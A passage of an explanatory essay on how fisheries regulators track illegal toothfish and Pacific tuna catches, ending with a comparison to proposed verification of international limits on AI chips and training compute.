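By 2014 only a handful of known poaching vessels remained, most fishing on the high seas. That December, a ship from the conservation group Sea Shepherd found one of them, the *Thunder*, and followed it for 110 days, until it sank off São Tomé and Príncipe in April 2015. The activists had no power to arrest anyone, but they could publish the *Thunder*'s position and make it hard for the crew to unload or resupply unnoticed. They also recovered gillnets the crew had left behind. A court in São Tomé later convicted the captain and two officers.

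The sinking put the ship out of action, but evidence was lost with it. It also drew attention to the few other vessels still poaching. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, circulated notices about them, and COLTO says that all of them have since been arrested or have sunk.

The *STS-50* was another vessel on CCAMLR's IUU list. It escaped from detention in Mozambique in early 2018, but port states and other governments had shared information about its identity and movements, and Indonesia's navy seized it that April.

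### Why the illegal catch fell

Miller estimated that illegal toothfish caught in CCAMLR's area from 1996–97 to 2002–03 was worth $518 million, and legal toothfish $486 million. Until about 1998–99, illegal fishing brought in nearly twice as much as legal fishing. Illegal catches then dropped, before the catch documents took effect in May 2000.

The documents therefore cannot have caused the first fall directly. Miller mentions a suggestion that poachers cut back because they knew the scheme was coming. Some may instead have obtained licences, which would lower the illegal catch figure without necessarily reducing the number of boats fishing. The French and Australian arrests also came before the scheme, so patrols fit the timing better than the documents do.

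The poachers may instead have left because they had caught so many fish that the trips were no longer profitable. Miller reports that poaching seriously damaged the stock around the Prince Edward Islands. Lower catch rates would have encouraged vessels to leave even without arrests.

However, depletion does not easily explain why poaching has stayed low. According to COLTO, the stocks that poachers overfished have recovered or are recovering. Toothfish are also worth far more than in the 1990s. If a shortage of fish had been the main obstacle, poachers would probably have returned.

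Poaching probably fell because patrols and catch documents together made it less profitable. Patrols raised the chance of losing a ship, documents lowered the price of the poached catch, and vessel lists made ports harder to use. Each measure also made the others more effective, since vessels needed more fuel to avoid patrols and had fewer places to buy it if they avoided ports. The figures cannot show how much of the fall each measure caused, because the measures overlapped and there was no similar fishery without them to compare.

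Prosecutors also began to pursue the people who owned the vessels or sold the fish. South Africa fined Hout Bay Fishing 40 million rand and revoked its licences. American prosecutors then charged people connected to the business with smuggling illegally caught lobster and toothfish into the United States. In March 2004 the main defendants pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $5 million.

Spain later acted against a small group of owners linked to several of the remaining vessels. Its fisheries authorities imposed heavy fines, but the Supreme Court ended a criminal case in 2016 because it found that Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over the alleged offences on the high seas. Pressure on a few owners could still make a large difference by then because the illegal fleet was small. COLTO says it numbered only 5–10 vessels for much of the period before 2014, so removing one cut the fleet by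 10–20%.

### Gillnets and the end of official estimates

As patrols tightened around the islands, poachers moved to areas off East Antarctica. CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (2010) found that illegal fishing was concentrated there in the 2009–10 season. Much of it was on the high seas, out of reach of the coastal states' patrols.

Many of the poachers had also switched from longlines to gillnets, which hang in the water and entangle fish. This made the usual catch estimate unreliable, because the licensed vessels nearby did not use gillnets and so provided no comparable daily catch rate. The scientists would also need to know how long each net stayed in the water. Fish can die and rot before the crew return, and a lost net can keep killing fish that no vessel records.

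Fewer sightings made the estimates even less certain. In 2009–10, Australian patrols saw poaching vessels outside the zone around Heard Island but could not rule out brief visits inside it. A report to CCAMLR therefore put the illegal catch in Australia's part of the area at 0–96 t, which left it unclear whether poaching there had stopped.

Agnew and Kirkwood (2005), in *A statistical method for estimating the level of IUU fishing*, combined the records of patrols around South Georgia with a computer simulation to account for vessels the patrols had not seen. The method produces a range of likely catches instead of assuming that unseen vessels caught nothing. But it depends on regular, well-documented patrols, which are hard to provide across a much larger area.

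CCAMLR has made no official estimate of the illegal catch since 2011, according to COLTO, which now makes its own from market prices and surveillance. COLTO estimates that the catch averaged less than 250 t a year in 2016–2020. That would be more than 99% below the 1996–97 peak of 32,673 t, but the two figures come from different methods. COLTO's members also benefit if buyers believe poaching has nearly ended. If the estimate is too low, the scientists who use it may underestimate how many fish are being lost.

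### Unclaimed gear and a licensed suspect

Nobody reported seeing a vessel from CCAMLR's IUU lists in the CCAMLR area during the 2020–21 season, but vessels recovered unidentified fishing gear there on 24 occasions between October 2020 and August 2021. Some of it may have come from licensed vessels, which also lose gear, although they are required to mark it. The finds are a reason to keep looking for poachers, but they are not enough to estimate how many there are.

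Britain also used satellites to look for suspicious vessels that season. It found activity near South Georgia and the Antarctic Peninsula that it could not match to any fishing, tourist or research vessel. Two aerial patrols then found no fishing vessels. The vessels could have left before the aircraft arrived, or the satellite detections could have been false.

Some known poachers had an official connection to CCAMLR. The *Nika* flew the flag of Panama, which had joined the convention. CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020) records that Panama asked for the ship to go on the IUU list because it had fished near South Georgia without a licence. When a flag state supports action against its own ship, it avoids the kind of deadlock that occurred over the *Palmer*.

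The *El Shaddai* is a more troubling case because it was a licensed South African longliner. In 2021, while South Africa was still investigating, members agreed to put the vessel on the IUU list based on information that it had fished in a closed part of CCAMLR's area in 2015 and 2016. The European Union added that it had fished without permission in a neighbouring area for 67 days in 2019, catching 66 t of toothfish. The vessel's representatives said they were shocked and had not known about the fishing in CCAMLR's area.

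A licensed vessel should be easier to check than an unlicensed one because officials know its owner and can demand its VMS and catch records. Yet about five years passed between the alleged fishing and the listing. The European Union asked South Africa what its review of those records had found and what it had done to prevent this from happening again.

At the same meeting, CCAMLR's secretariat proposed ways to improve the VMS, including position reports from a buffer zone outside the commission's area. Such reports could show where a vessel was before it crossed the boundary. Some members objected to regulating vessels outside the area, so the proposal failed. The committee also failed to agree on a survey of the terminals that members' vessels use, although some members offered to take part voluntarily.

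## Why a vessel's track does not show how much it caught

When CCAMLR's scientists estimated the poachers' catch from sightings, they had to assume how much toothfish each vessel caught per day. Analysts have the same problem with licensed vessels, even with perfect tracking.

Suppose two licensed longliners leave port together and follow identical tracks, a mile apart. Each catches 100 t, but one skipper reports 100 t and the other reports 60 t. Their position records show the same speeds, courses and dates, so position data cannot show which skipper lied. More frequent position reports would not help. An official might wonder why one vessel reported so much less than the other, but catches vary between boats, and if both skippers reported 60 t there would be no difference to notice.

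### From effort to catch

Fisheries scientists relate catch to fishing with a standard equation:

**C = q × E × B**

*C* is the catch. *E* is fishing effort, such as the number of days vessels fish. *B* is the biomass, the total weight of the stock. *q* is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. If a stock weighs 1,000,000 t and each vessel-day removes 0.001% of it, or 10 t, then 1,000 vessel-days produce a catch of 10,000 t.

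Tracking measures only *E*, and only roughly. The other two terms have to come from other sources, which is why the estimate of the squid catch in North Korean waters was much less reliable than the count of vessels.

The equation also gives an average catch, but a purse seiner may catch nothing one day and 100 t the next. For schooling fish, catchability can rise as the stock shrinks, because crews can still find the remaining schools.

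### Rising catchability

Catchability changes as crews get better equipment. If it rises 3% a year and the biomass stays the same, the 1,000 vessel-days above will produce, after ten years,

**1,000 days × 10 t × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 13,400 t**

The tracks would show the same amount of fishing as before, although the catch had grown by a third.

Fishing power does rise, though probably by less than 3% a year on average. Palomares and Pauly examined more than 50 studies of fishing power and found an average increase of about 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years*. They attributed it to equipment such as satellite navigation, echo-sounders and acoustic cameras. At 2% a year, the same 1,000 days would produce about 12,200 t after ten years and twice the original catch after 35. The rate in any one fishery may be well above or below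 this average.

In tropical tuna fisheries, drifting buoys have probably added to the rise. Crews release rafts that attract tuna, known as fish aggregating devices (FADs), and attach buoys that report the rafts' positions by satellite. Many buoys also carry sonar that estimates how much fish is underneath. A skipper can steer straight to the most promising raft instead of searching for a school, but the vessel's track shows a day at sea in either case.

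Pauly complained in a University of British Columbia release that short-term studies count only nominal effort, such as the number of longliners fishing in a year, and ignore how technology increases each boat's effective effort. That omission can hide a decline in the stock. If a fleet's catch stays at 10 t a day for ten years while catchability rises 3% a year, the biomass must have fallen by about a quarter.

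Counting boats can also lead to overestimates of the catch. The world's fishing fleet grew from about 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015, but it caught less for the same effort, according to Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019). Multiplying the larger fleet by 1950 catch rates would therefore give too high a figure.

### A limit counted in days

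Because tracking measures effort better than catch, governments can limit days at sea instead of tonnes. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a group of Pacific island countries, do this for purse seiners in their exclusive economic zones. Their Vessel Day Scheme has operated since 1 December 2007, according to PNA (2010).

Each year the members agree on a total number of fishing days and divide it among themselves by a method they keep confidential. The current rules, PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), cover eight countries: Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. The countries charge vessel owners for the days and may transfer days to one another.

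The scheme counts days from position reports, which each purse seiner must send at least every hour. If a vessel fishes in two countries' zones on the same day, the scheme splits the day between them in proportion to the time spent in each. A vessel that spends 18 hours fishing off Kiribati and six off Nauru uses three-quarters of a day from Kiribati's allocation and a quarter from Nauru's.

Each day of fishing uses half a day of the allowance for a vessel under 50 metres, a full day for one of 50–80 metres, and a day and a half for one over 80 metres. These length bands account only crudely for fishing power. An owner planning a new vessel has a reason to keep it just under 80 metres and spend the money on better equipment.

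If a country exceeds its allocation by fewer than 100 days, it loses the excess from the following year's allocation, so in effect it has only used those days early. If the excess is 100 days or more, it loses 120% of it. Countries cannot carry unused days forward.

The limit has stopped some fishing. In its report on 2011, PNA said at least two zones had closed when they reached their limits. Nauru recorded 1,697 days against an allocation of 1,653, and the Marshall Islands recorded 2,236 against 2,234. Kiribati used 4,376 of its 5,450. Nauru and the Marshall Islands may not have broken their limits, because members were also trading days that year.

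### Arguments over non-fishing days

A day without fishing does not count, but the rules define fishing broadly enough to include a day spent searching for tuna without putting the net in the water. To have a day excluded, the operator must apply for a "non-fishing day" by the 15th of the following month and give one of the accepted reasons.

| Reason | Main conditions | What the track can show |
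|---|---|---|
| Crossing a zone, or returning to port | Advance notice, stowed gear, a straight course and a steady speed | Course and speed, but not whether the crew stowed the gear |
| Breakdown | It prevents the vessel from fishing all day | That the vessel drifted, but not why |
| Bad weather | It prevents any fishing activity; the captain notifies the licensing country | Position, which officials can compare with weather records |
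| Net repairs | No fishing activity that day | Little |
| Releasing or retrieving FADs | No fishing activity that day; a check against the observer's report | Little |
| Refuelling at sea | No fishing activity that day; a check against the observer's report | A possible meeting with a tanker |

Owners and officials can easily disagree about whether a day counts as a fishing day. Suppose a vessel drifts for 24 hours. The owner says its engine failed, while an official suspects that the crew spent the day looking for tuna. If a fishing day cost $10,000, 20 such claims a year would be worth $200,000 to the owner. A single stop to fish during a declared passage can also have severe consequences for a skipper, because every day of that passage then counts as a fishing day.

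The treatment of FADs is also disputed. The scheme's general definition of fishing includes placing them, but under its list of non-fishing days, a day spent releasing them can go uncounted if the crew does no other fishing. An owner could therefore use an uncounted day to prepare for later catches.

A government that decides non-fishing claims has mixed interests. If it rejects a claim, the owner may have to buy another day. If it accepts the claim and is close to its limit, it gains a day that it can sell to somebody else. The observer's report is the best independent evidence, but not every trip has an observer. *Towards the Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (Souter, Harris and colleagues, 2016) already treated checking these claims as a priority.

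### What a limit on days leaves open

The scheme limits how long licensed purse seiners fish in members' zones. It does not count time in archipelagic waters (the enclosed seas between a country's islands) or time that unlicensed vessels spend in a zone, and it does not limit how much a vessel catches in a day. An owner who has paid for a day will want to get as much from it as possible, so the scheme encourages the rise in catchability that weakens it.

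PNA rules require members to review any such rise every year and keep it from harming the fishery, for example by restricting vessel size, storage capacity or the use of FADs. Members could also cut the number of days. With catchability rising 2% a year, a limit of 40,000 days would have to fall to about 32,800 over ten years to stop vessels from removing a growing share of the stock.

A day's catch can also include species the vessel was not targeting. Purse seiners in these waters mainly target skipjack, but *Stabilising cooperation through pragmatic tolerance* (Yeeting, Weikard and colleagues, 2017) notes concern about their growing impact on yellowfin and bigeye. A limit on days counts a day that yields 30 t of skipjack the same as one that yields 20 t of skipjack and 10 t of young bigeye.

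Limiting days still has advantages. Officials can count days as they happen, and an owner who pays by the day cannot lower the fees by hiding catch. A limit on days also adjusts to the stock. If biomass falls by half, the equation predicts that the same number of days will bring in half the catch, while a fixed limit in tonnes would let the fleet take twice as large a share of the remaining fish.

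The governments that sell the days voted unanimously in 2016 to keep the scheme and said it had raised their revenue by more than 500% in six years, according to Saving Seafood's *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016). New Zealand was among the countries arguing for a different approach. The increase in revenue is not evidence that the scheme has controlled the catch.

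### How much Pacific tuna goes misreported

Two studies by the consultancy MRAG Asia Pacific suggest that vessels with permission to fish account for most of the tonnage involved in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing in the Pacific. Souter and colleagues made the first estimate in 2016, and *The Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (Souter, Lowe and colleagues, 2021) updated it.

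Both studies estimated each type of offence separately and added the results. For unlicensed fishing, they multiplied the number of days by licensed vessels' average daily catch, much as CCAMLR's scientists had done for toothfish.

Nobody knew the number of unlicensed days, so the researchers chose a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate with the help of Pacific officials. For longliners that held only high-seas permits but might stray into the tropical islands' zones, the 2021 study's range was 104–1,036 days a year, with a best estimate of 518. A computer then drew values from all these ranges 10,000 times to produce a spread of possible totals.

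| | 2016 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2010–2015 | 2017–2019 |
| Best estimate per year | 306,440 t | 192,186 t |
| 90% range | 276,546–338,475 t | 183,809–200,884 t |
| Value of the fish | $616 million | $333 million |
| Share from misreporting | 54% | 89% |
| Share from breaches of other licence conditions | 29% | 3% |
| Share from offences after the catch, such as illegal transfers | 13% | 3% |
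| Share from unlicensed fishing | 4% | 5% |

The 2021 study attributes the largest changes from the first study to better or different data, especially on illegal transfers and on FAD fishing during closed periods. The shares in the table imply about 165,000 t of misreporting in the first study and 171,000 t in the second, so there is no sign that misreporting shrank. The head of the Forum Fisheries Agency nevertheless took the lower total as proof that regional cooperation was working, according to the agency.

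The small share attributed to unlicensed fishing is uncertain because it rests largely on expert judgement. Palau's patrols regularly found small purse seiners from the Philippines that sent no VMS or AIS signals, up to five groups on a busy day. The study allowed for 50 to 500 days of this fishing a year. But unlicensed vessels would have to catch many times the best estimate to match the misreported tonnage.

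The misreporting figure has a different weakness, because much of it may be honest error. Souter and colleagues compared logbooks with observers' reports from 1,930 purse-seine trips. They ignored differences of up to 10% and counted larger ones in full as misreporting, so a logbook that was 11% off added 11% to the total. They chose the 10% threshold as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that 0% or 20% would have given a different result. The 90% range in the table does not reflect that choice, so it makes the total look more certain than it is.

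Observers also estimate weights by eye, so either they or the skipper could be wrong. On average, the logbooks overstated skipjack and understated yellowfin and bigeye. This pattern would result if crews recorded mixed catches as mostly skipjack, whether carelessly or on purpose. The study's total includes over-reported fish, so it is not the weight of fish missing from the records.

### Exaggerated losses

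John Hampton, a former chief fisheries scientist at the Pacific Community, argues in ISSF's *Setting the Record Straight on IUU Fishing* (2026) that press reports exaggerate illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. Many still use the 2016 figures, and many treat the value of the fish as money that island governments have lost. For instance, RNZ's *Illegal fishing in Pacific much lower than 2016 level, says report* (2022) described the 2016 estimate as "losses of over US$600 million a year".

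The governments would never have received the full value of those fish, because they earn fees for fishing days. According to the 2021 study, the profit associated with IUU fishing was about $43 million a year, and even this might overstate what governments lost. Hampton estimates that unlicensed fishing, the only category he considers a direct loss of revenue, costs them $15–18 million.

Hampton's point about revenue is sound, but lost revenue is a poor measure of harm to the stock. When a licensed crew leaves a bigeye out of its logbook, the government may lose no fees, but the stock still has one fish fewer and the catch is missing from the scientists' data. Hampton himself calls for more scrutiny of longliners, which persistently under-report bigeye and billfish.

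He is more confident about purse seiners, where he says observers' samples routinely correct errors in the logbooks. That requires an observer on every trip, which the fleet has not had since the pandemic. He also attributes 72% of the total to misreporting by purse seiners, but in the study 72% is their share of all IUU fishing. The mistake is small because most of that share is misreporting.

### The 2009 global estimate

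Global totals are much less reliable than these regional ones. In 2009, Agnew and colleagues estimated that illegal and unreported fishing took 11–26 million t of fish a year worldwide. People still quote the figure, but it predates the port state agreement and most public satellite tracking, so it cannot describe fishing today.

Its range is also too wide to show a trend. If the true amount had fallen from 22 million to 11 million tonnes, both figures would still be within that range.

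Souter and colleagues describe the 2009 study as "top-down". Such studies typically start from the reported catch and assume that some proportion of it is illegal or unreported. This allows estimates for places with few data, but an error in the assumed proportion affects the estimate for the whole catch. The study's figure for the western Pacific, $707 million to $1.56 billion, also covered shrimp, bottom-dwelling fish and parts of Indonesia and the Philippines, so it can't be used as an earlier estimate of the problem in tuna fisheries that the Pacific studies measured.

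### Bounding the catch from several records

Officials who cannot measure a vessel's catch directly can narrow it down by combining records. The skipper in the earlier example caught 100 t and reported 60 t. Suppose he kept 88 t and threw back 12 t, and his hold has room for 150 t.

| Record | What it shows | Conclusion | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold size and track | Room for 150 t; one port call and no meetings at sea | He kept at most 150 t | The track may miss a transfer |
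| Weight at the dock | 88 t | He kept at least 88 t | Some fish may come from another vessel or an earlier trip |
| Buyer's receipts | 87 t | The dock weight is about right | The buyer may have copied a false document |
| Deck counts from a sample of the video | 9–15 t thrown back | He caught 97–103 t in all | The sample may be unrepresentative, or discards may be out of view |

The 150 t ceiling is too high to expose the false report, but the dock weight alone exposes it. The deck counts bring the estimate close to the true catch. The track shows how often the vessel could have unloaded, which matters because two unloadings would have raised the ceiling to 300 t.

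British Columbia already combines dockside counts with camera audits, but WCPFC's secretariat still has no landing records to link to transfers at sea.

Buyers' records are a promising check on purse seiners' catches. Since about 2013, more than 20 tuna processors have given WCPFC their receipts under an ISSF initiative. In early comparisons, observers' figures were closer to the canneries' figures than those in the logbooks were. The companies' terms for sharing the receipts did not allow Souter and colleagues to use them.

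More records narrow the range only if they are independent. If the skipper writes a false figure of 60 t in the logbook, a bribed port official copies it onto a certificate, and the buyer accepts that certificate, all three documents will agree but be wrong. A country's trade statistics can reveal such fraud if exports exceed its fleet's reported catch, but they cannot identify the vessel.

Species substitution can go undetected even when the catch is weighed honestly if nobody checks the species. Souter and colleagues compared logbooks with counts at the dock for 2,513 tropical longline trips. The skippers had recorded a total of 725,008 albacore, yellowfin and bigeye, and the dockside monitors counted 729,348, a difference of 0.6%. But the skippers had recorded 7.1% too few bigeye and 5.9% too many yellowfin. Some may have recorded small bigeye as yellowfin to stay within the bigeye limit,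 or confused the two. The comparison covered vessels that unloaded in the islands' own ports, so it is weak evidence about the distant-water fleets that rarely go there.

In 2017, two Chinese-flagged longliners fished without authorisation near New Zealand's EEZ and recorded southern bluefin tuna as bigeye. Their owners were fined for both offences. The vessels' tracks could have revealed the unauthorised fishing, but someone had to examine the fish to discover that the species was misrecorded.

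Discards are the least certain part of any such estimate. The 2021 study could compare the discards in longliners' logbooks with observers' records for only 25 trips in the tropical fishery and 72 in the southern one.

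## Parallels with monitoring AI chips and training runs

Some researchers want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement. As in fisheries, inspectors would find it easier to locate the equipment than to learn what its owner does with it.

Companies build advanced AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, or GPUs, which they install by the thousand in data centres. To train a model, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it gives useful answers. Most of these chips can also run a finished model for its users, which engineers call inference. Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run:

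**training compute = chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used**

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the run performs about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in total.

The models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable, so capping compute would roughly cap capability. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verification calls compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. MIRI, a research institute, believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it favours an agreement to prevent that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal for verifiers to locate every sizeable cluster of AI chips and check that it runs existing models but does no large-scale training.

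### The proposed checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the report that MIRI summarised, explains how verifiers could enforce a cap. They would locate the chips, rule out sites too small for a large training run, and check what the other sites are doing. Each of those sites would keep a registry of the work its chips do. After verifiers had tested the registry, the operator would have to show that the unexplained hours of chip time were too few for a violation.

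Most proposals rely on people as well as devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five tamper-proof cameras, and four monitoring mechanisms on the chips.

Researchers in this field usually look to nuclear arms control for precedents. They do not seem to have published a comparison with fisheries, so the pairings in this table are original.

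| Fisheries check | AI counterpart | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel register and VMS | Chip register and location checks | Tracking software on some chips; a central register is only a proposal |
| Radar search for vessels | Satellite and power-use search for data centres | Satellites can show large sites; hidden ones may be hard to find |
| Port inspection | Inspectors who count chips in data centres | US export officials already inspect some sites |
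| Observers | Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | Methods for testing models are immature |
| Cameras and audited logbooks | Records of chip activity, with some work run again | Owners can log power and utilisation; the rest is mostly design |
| Supervised transshipment | Tracing of resold chips | Checks on export papers and buyers |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they examined would need years of research and development. Physical inspections were an exception, since they could start as soon as governments allowed them.

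### Chip location and VMS

The AI counterpart of a VMS report is a "ping". A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip proves its identity in its reply with a secret key. The server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so

**maximum distance = ½ × delay × 200 km per millisecond**

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a message, it is at most 1,000 km away. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, satellite navigation would not work as well, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls.

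One advantage of a ping over VMS is that the server measures the delay itself instead of relying on coordinates from the equipment. But a ping shares some of VMS's weaknesses. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device could respond in its place, much as a crew can move a VMS terminal to another boat. A late reply is as ambiguous as a missing VMS report, since the chip may be abroad or the network may be slow. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that a chip cannot respond while in transit or in a warehouse.

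Tracking AI chips with pings is estimated to cost under $1 million for new firmware, the chip's built-in software, and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects pings to give investigators leads to follow up with physical inspections, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

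The American chip designer Nvidia already offers tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. In November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations, according to *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026). The software can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation.

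The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some kind of location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Act would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or pings, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A sworn statement is no more reliable than a skipper's logbook unless somebody audits it, so the law's value would depend heavily on which of these methods officials accepted. The Act also would not let officials disable a chip found in the wrong country.

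Who receives the data matters, as it does with VMS. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, which profits from selling chips to the customers it would be checking. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for a ping system. An agreement between the United States and China would need a body that both governments trusted to receive the data, and China is unlikely to accept one run by an American chip company.

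### Satellite search for data centres and vessels

A register covers only the chips that somebody has declared or traced. To find others, verifiers could search for data centres from space, as researchers search for vessels that do not broadcast their position. A large data centre is easier to find than a fishing boat because it stays in one place and needs a lot of electricity and cooling. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would use 150 megawatts. Satellite images could show the power lines and cooling equipment, and the electricity company's records could show the demand.

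Small sites are harder to find, just as radar misses many small boats. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. At the same rate, each site would use 7.5 megawatts, no more than a factory or an ordinary data centre might use, and an image of the building would not show what kind of computers were inside. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

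Even a nearly complete register could miss too many chips. If the world had 10 million AI chips, a register covering 99% of them would miss 100,000, ten times as many as the training run in the earlier example used. Avellar and Grunewald cite a nuclear precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

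### Inspectors, embedded evaluators and observers

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the chips in the racks with the register, but must also check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

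Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies would be closer to fisheries observers. They could question staff, read internal records and test models before release. They might also notice things chip records would not show, such as a new method that makes a small training run unusually effective. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can be used to test many kinds of claim.

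Evaluators would probably face some of the same problems as observers. Evaluators who depend on an AI company for pay or access have a reason to avoid offending it. The company could also show them its ordinary projects and keep a prohibited one at another site, much as a fleet can discard fish on trips without an observer.

Measurement is harder for an AI evaluator than for a fisheries observer. An observer who misjudges the weight of a net full of tuna is still measuring something well defined. MIRI notes that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. An evaluator could examine a model honestly and miss a dangerous ability because nobody had designed a test for it.

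### Activity records and cameras

Logging chip activity would be the data-centre equivalent of putting cameras on a fishing deck. Fleet Intelligence already logs power use, temperature and how busy the chips are, mainly to help owners find faults and idle equipment. These figures are weak evidence of what the chips computed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to disguise the training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks.

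Verifiers could then rerun a random sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. This resembles British Columbia's video audit of logbooks. If an operator falsifies 5 out of 100 pieces of work and verifiers rerun 10 of them, they have about a 42% chance of picking at least one false piece. The comparison could be more exact than a video review if the same code gives the same result on both sets of chips.

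Sampling the declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out, so verifiers also need to account for the chips' total time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. If verifiers can explain 95% of them, about 4.4 million remain. The 90-day training run in the earlier example needed 21.6 million chip-hours, so an operator would have to spread it across the unexplained time of five such data centres to hide it.

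The main obstacle is the trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To rerun the work, verifiers would need a company's code and data, and neither side would want the other to steal them.

Another option is to restrict the equipment, as fisheries managers restrict fishing gear. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would still have to monitor the site to make sure nobody added faster connections.

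### Chip resale and transshipment

A chip can change hands several times before it reaches a data centre, and the seller may not know where it ends up. A few large distributors supply a much more scattered network of resellers, which American officials find hard to follow abroad. But chips are easier to tell apart than fish, because each advanced chip has its own serial number and cryptographic identity, while bigeye tuna from three longliners looks the same in a carrier's hold.

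Avellar and Grunewald propose using this in random recalls. An official would pick a serial number, and that chip's owner would have 24–48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner who had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. Fisheries officials have no equivalent, because they cannot recall a fish for inspection once it has been eaten.

Estimates of chip smuggling, like estimates of IUU fishing, are too uncertain to show whether enforcement is working. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, equal to 10% of the country's training capacity, with higher estimates reaching 40%. In October 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant, though the company has an interest in a low figure.

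A company can also get computing power without moving any chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese firms rent it from data centres in other countries. A location check would find all of those chips where they were supposed to be. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted shipments to several countries where Chinese firms had rented chips.

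### A compute limit that loosens

The closest parallel with fisheries is that a chip's location does not show what the chip is computing. Two data centres could run the same number of chips at full power for 90 days, one to answer customers' questions and the other to train a prohibited model. Their location records would look the same, like the tracks of the two longliners with different logbooks. Hoefer (2025) made a similar objection to the Chip Security Act in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He wrote that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

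Even if verifiers knew the exact training compute, they would not know how capable the model was. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, which is known as algorithmic progress. It weakens a compute limit in the same way that rising catchability weakens a limit on fishing days. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *T* months, then after *m* months a fixed limit allows training that is worth

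**2^(m ÷ T) times as much as at the start**

The table applies three hypothetical rates over three years, the length of one block of southern bluefin limits.

| Compute needed for the same capability halves every | Value of a fixed limit after three years | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.8 times the original | 35% of the original |
| 12 months | 8 times | 12.5% |
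| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4% |

With catchability rising 2% a year, a limit on fishing days loosens by about 6% in three years. At the slowest of these rates, the compute limit loosens more in three years than a day limit does in 50. A shrinking stock also slows the loosening of a day limit by reducing the catch per day, whereas nothing comparable offsets algorithmic progress.

Governments could lower the compute limit regularly, as Pacific countries can cut the number of fishing days. But a lower limit is harder to verify. If the compute needed for a prohibited run halved every year, a run that once needed 10,000 chips for 90 days would need only 1,250 after three years, so verifiers would have to watch much smaller sites. The run would also take only 2.7 million chip-hours, few enough to hide within the 4.4 million that one large data centre could leave unexplained each year. When the agreement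 began, that margin of error would have been too small to hide the run.

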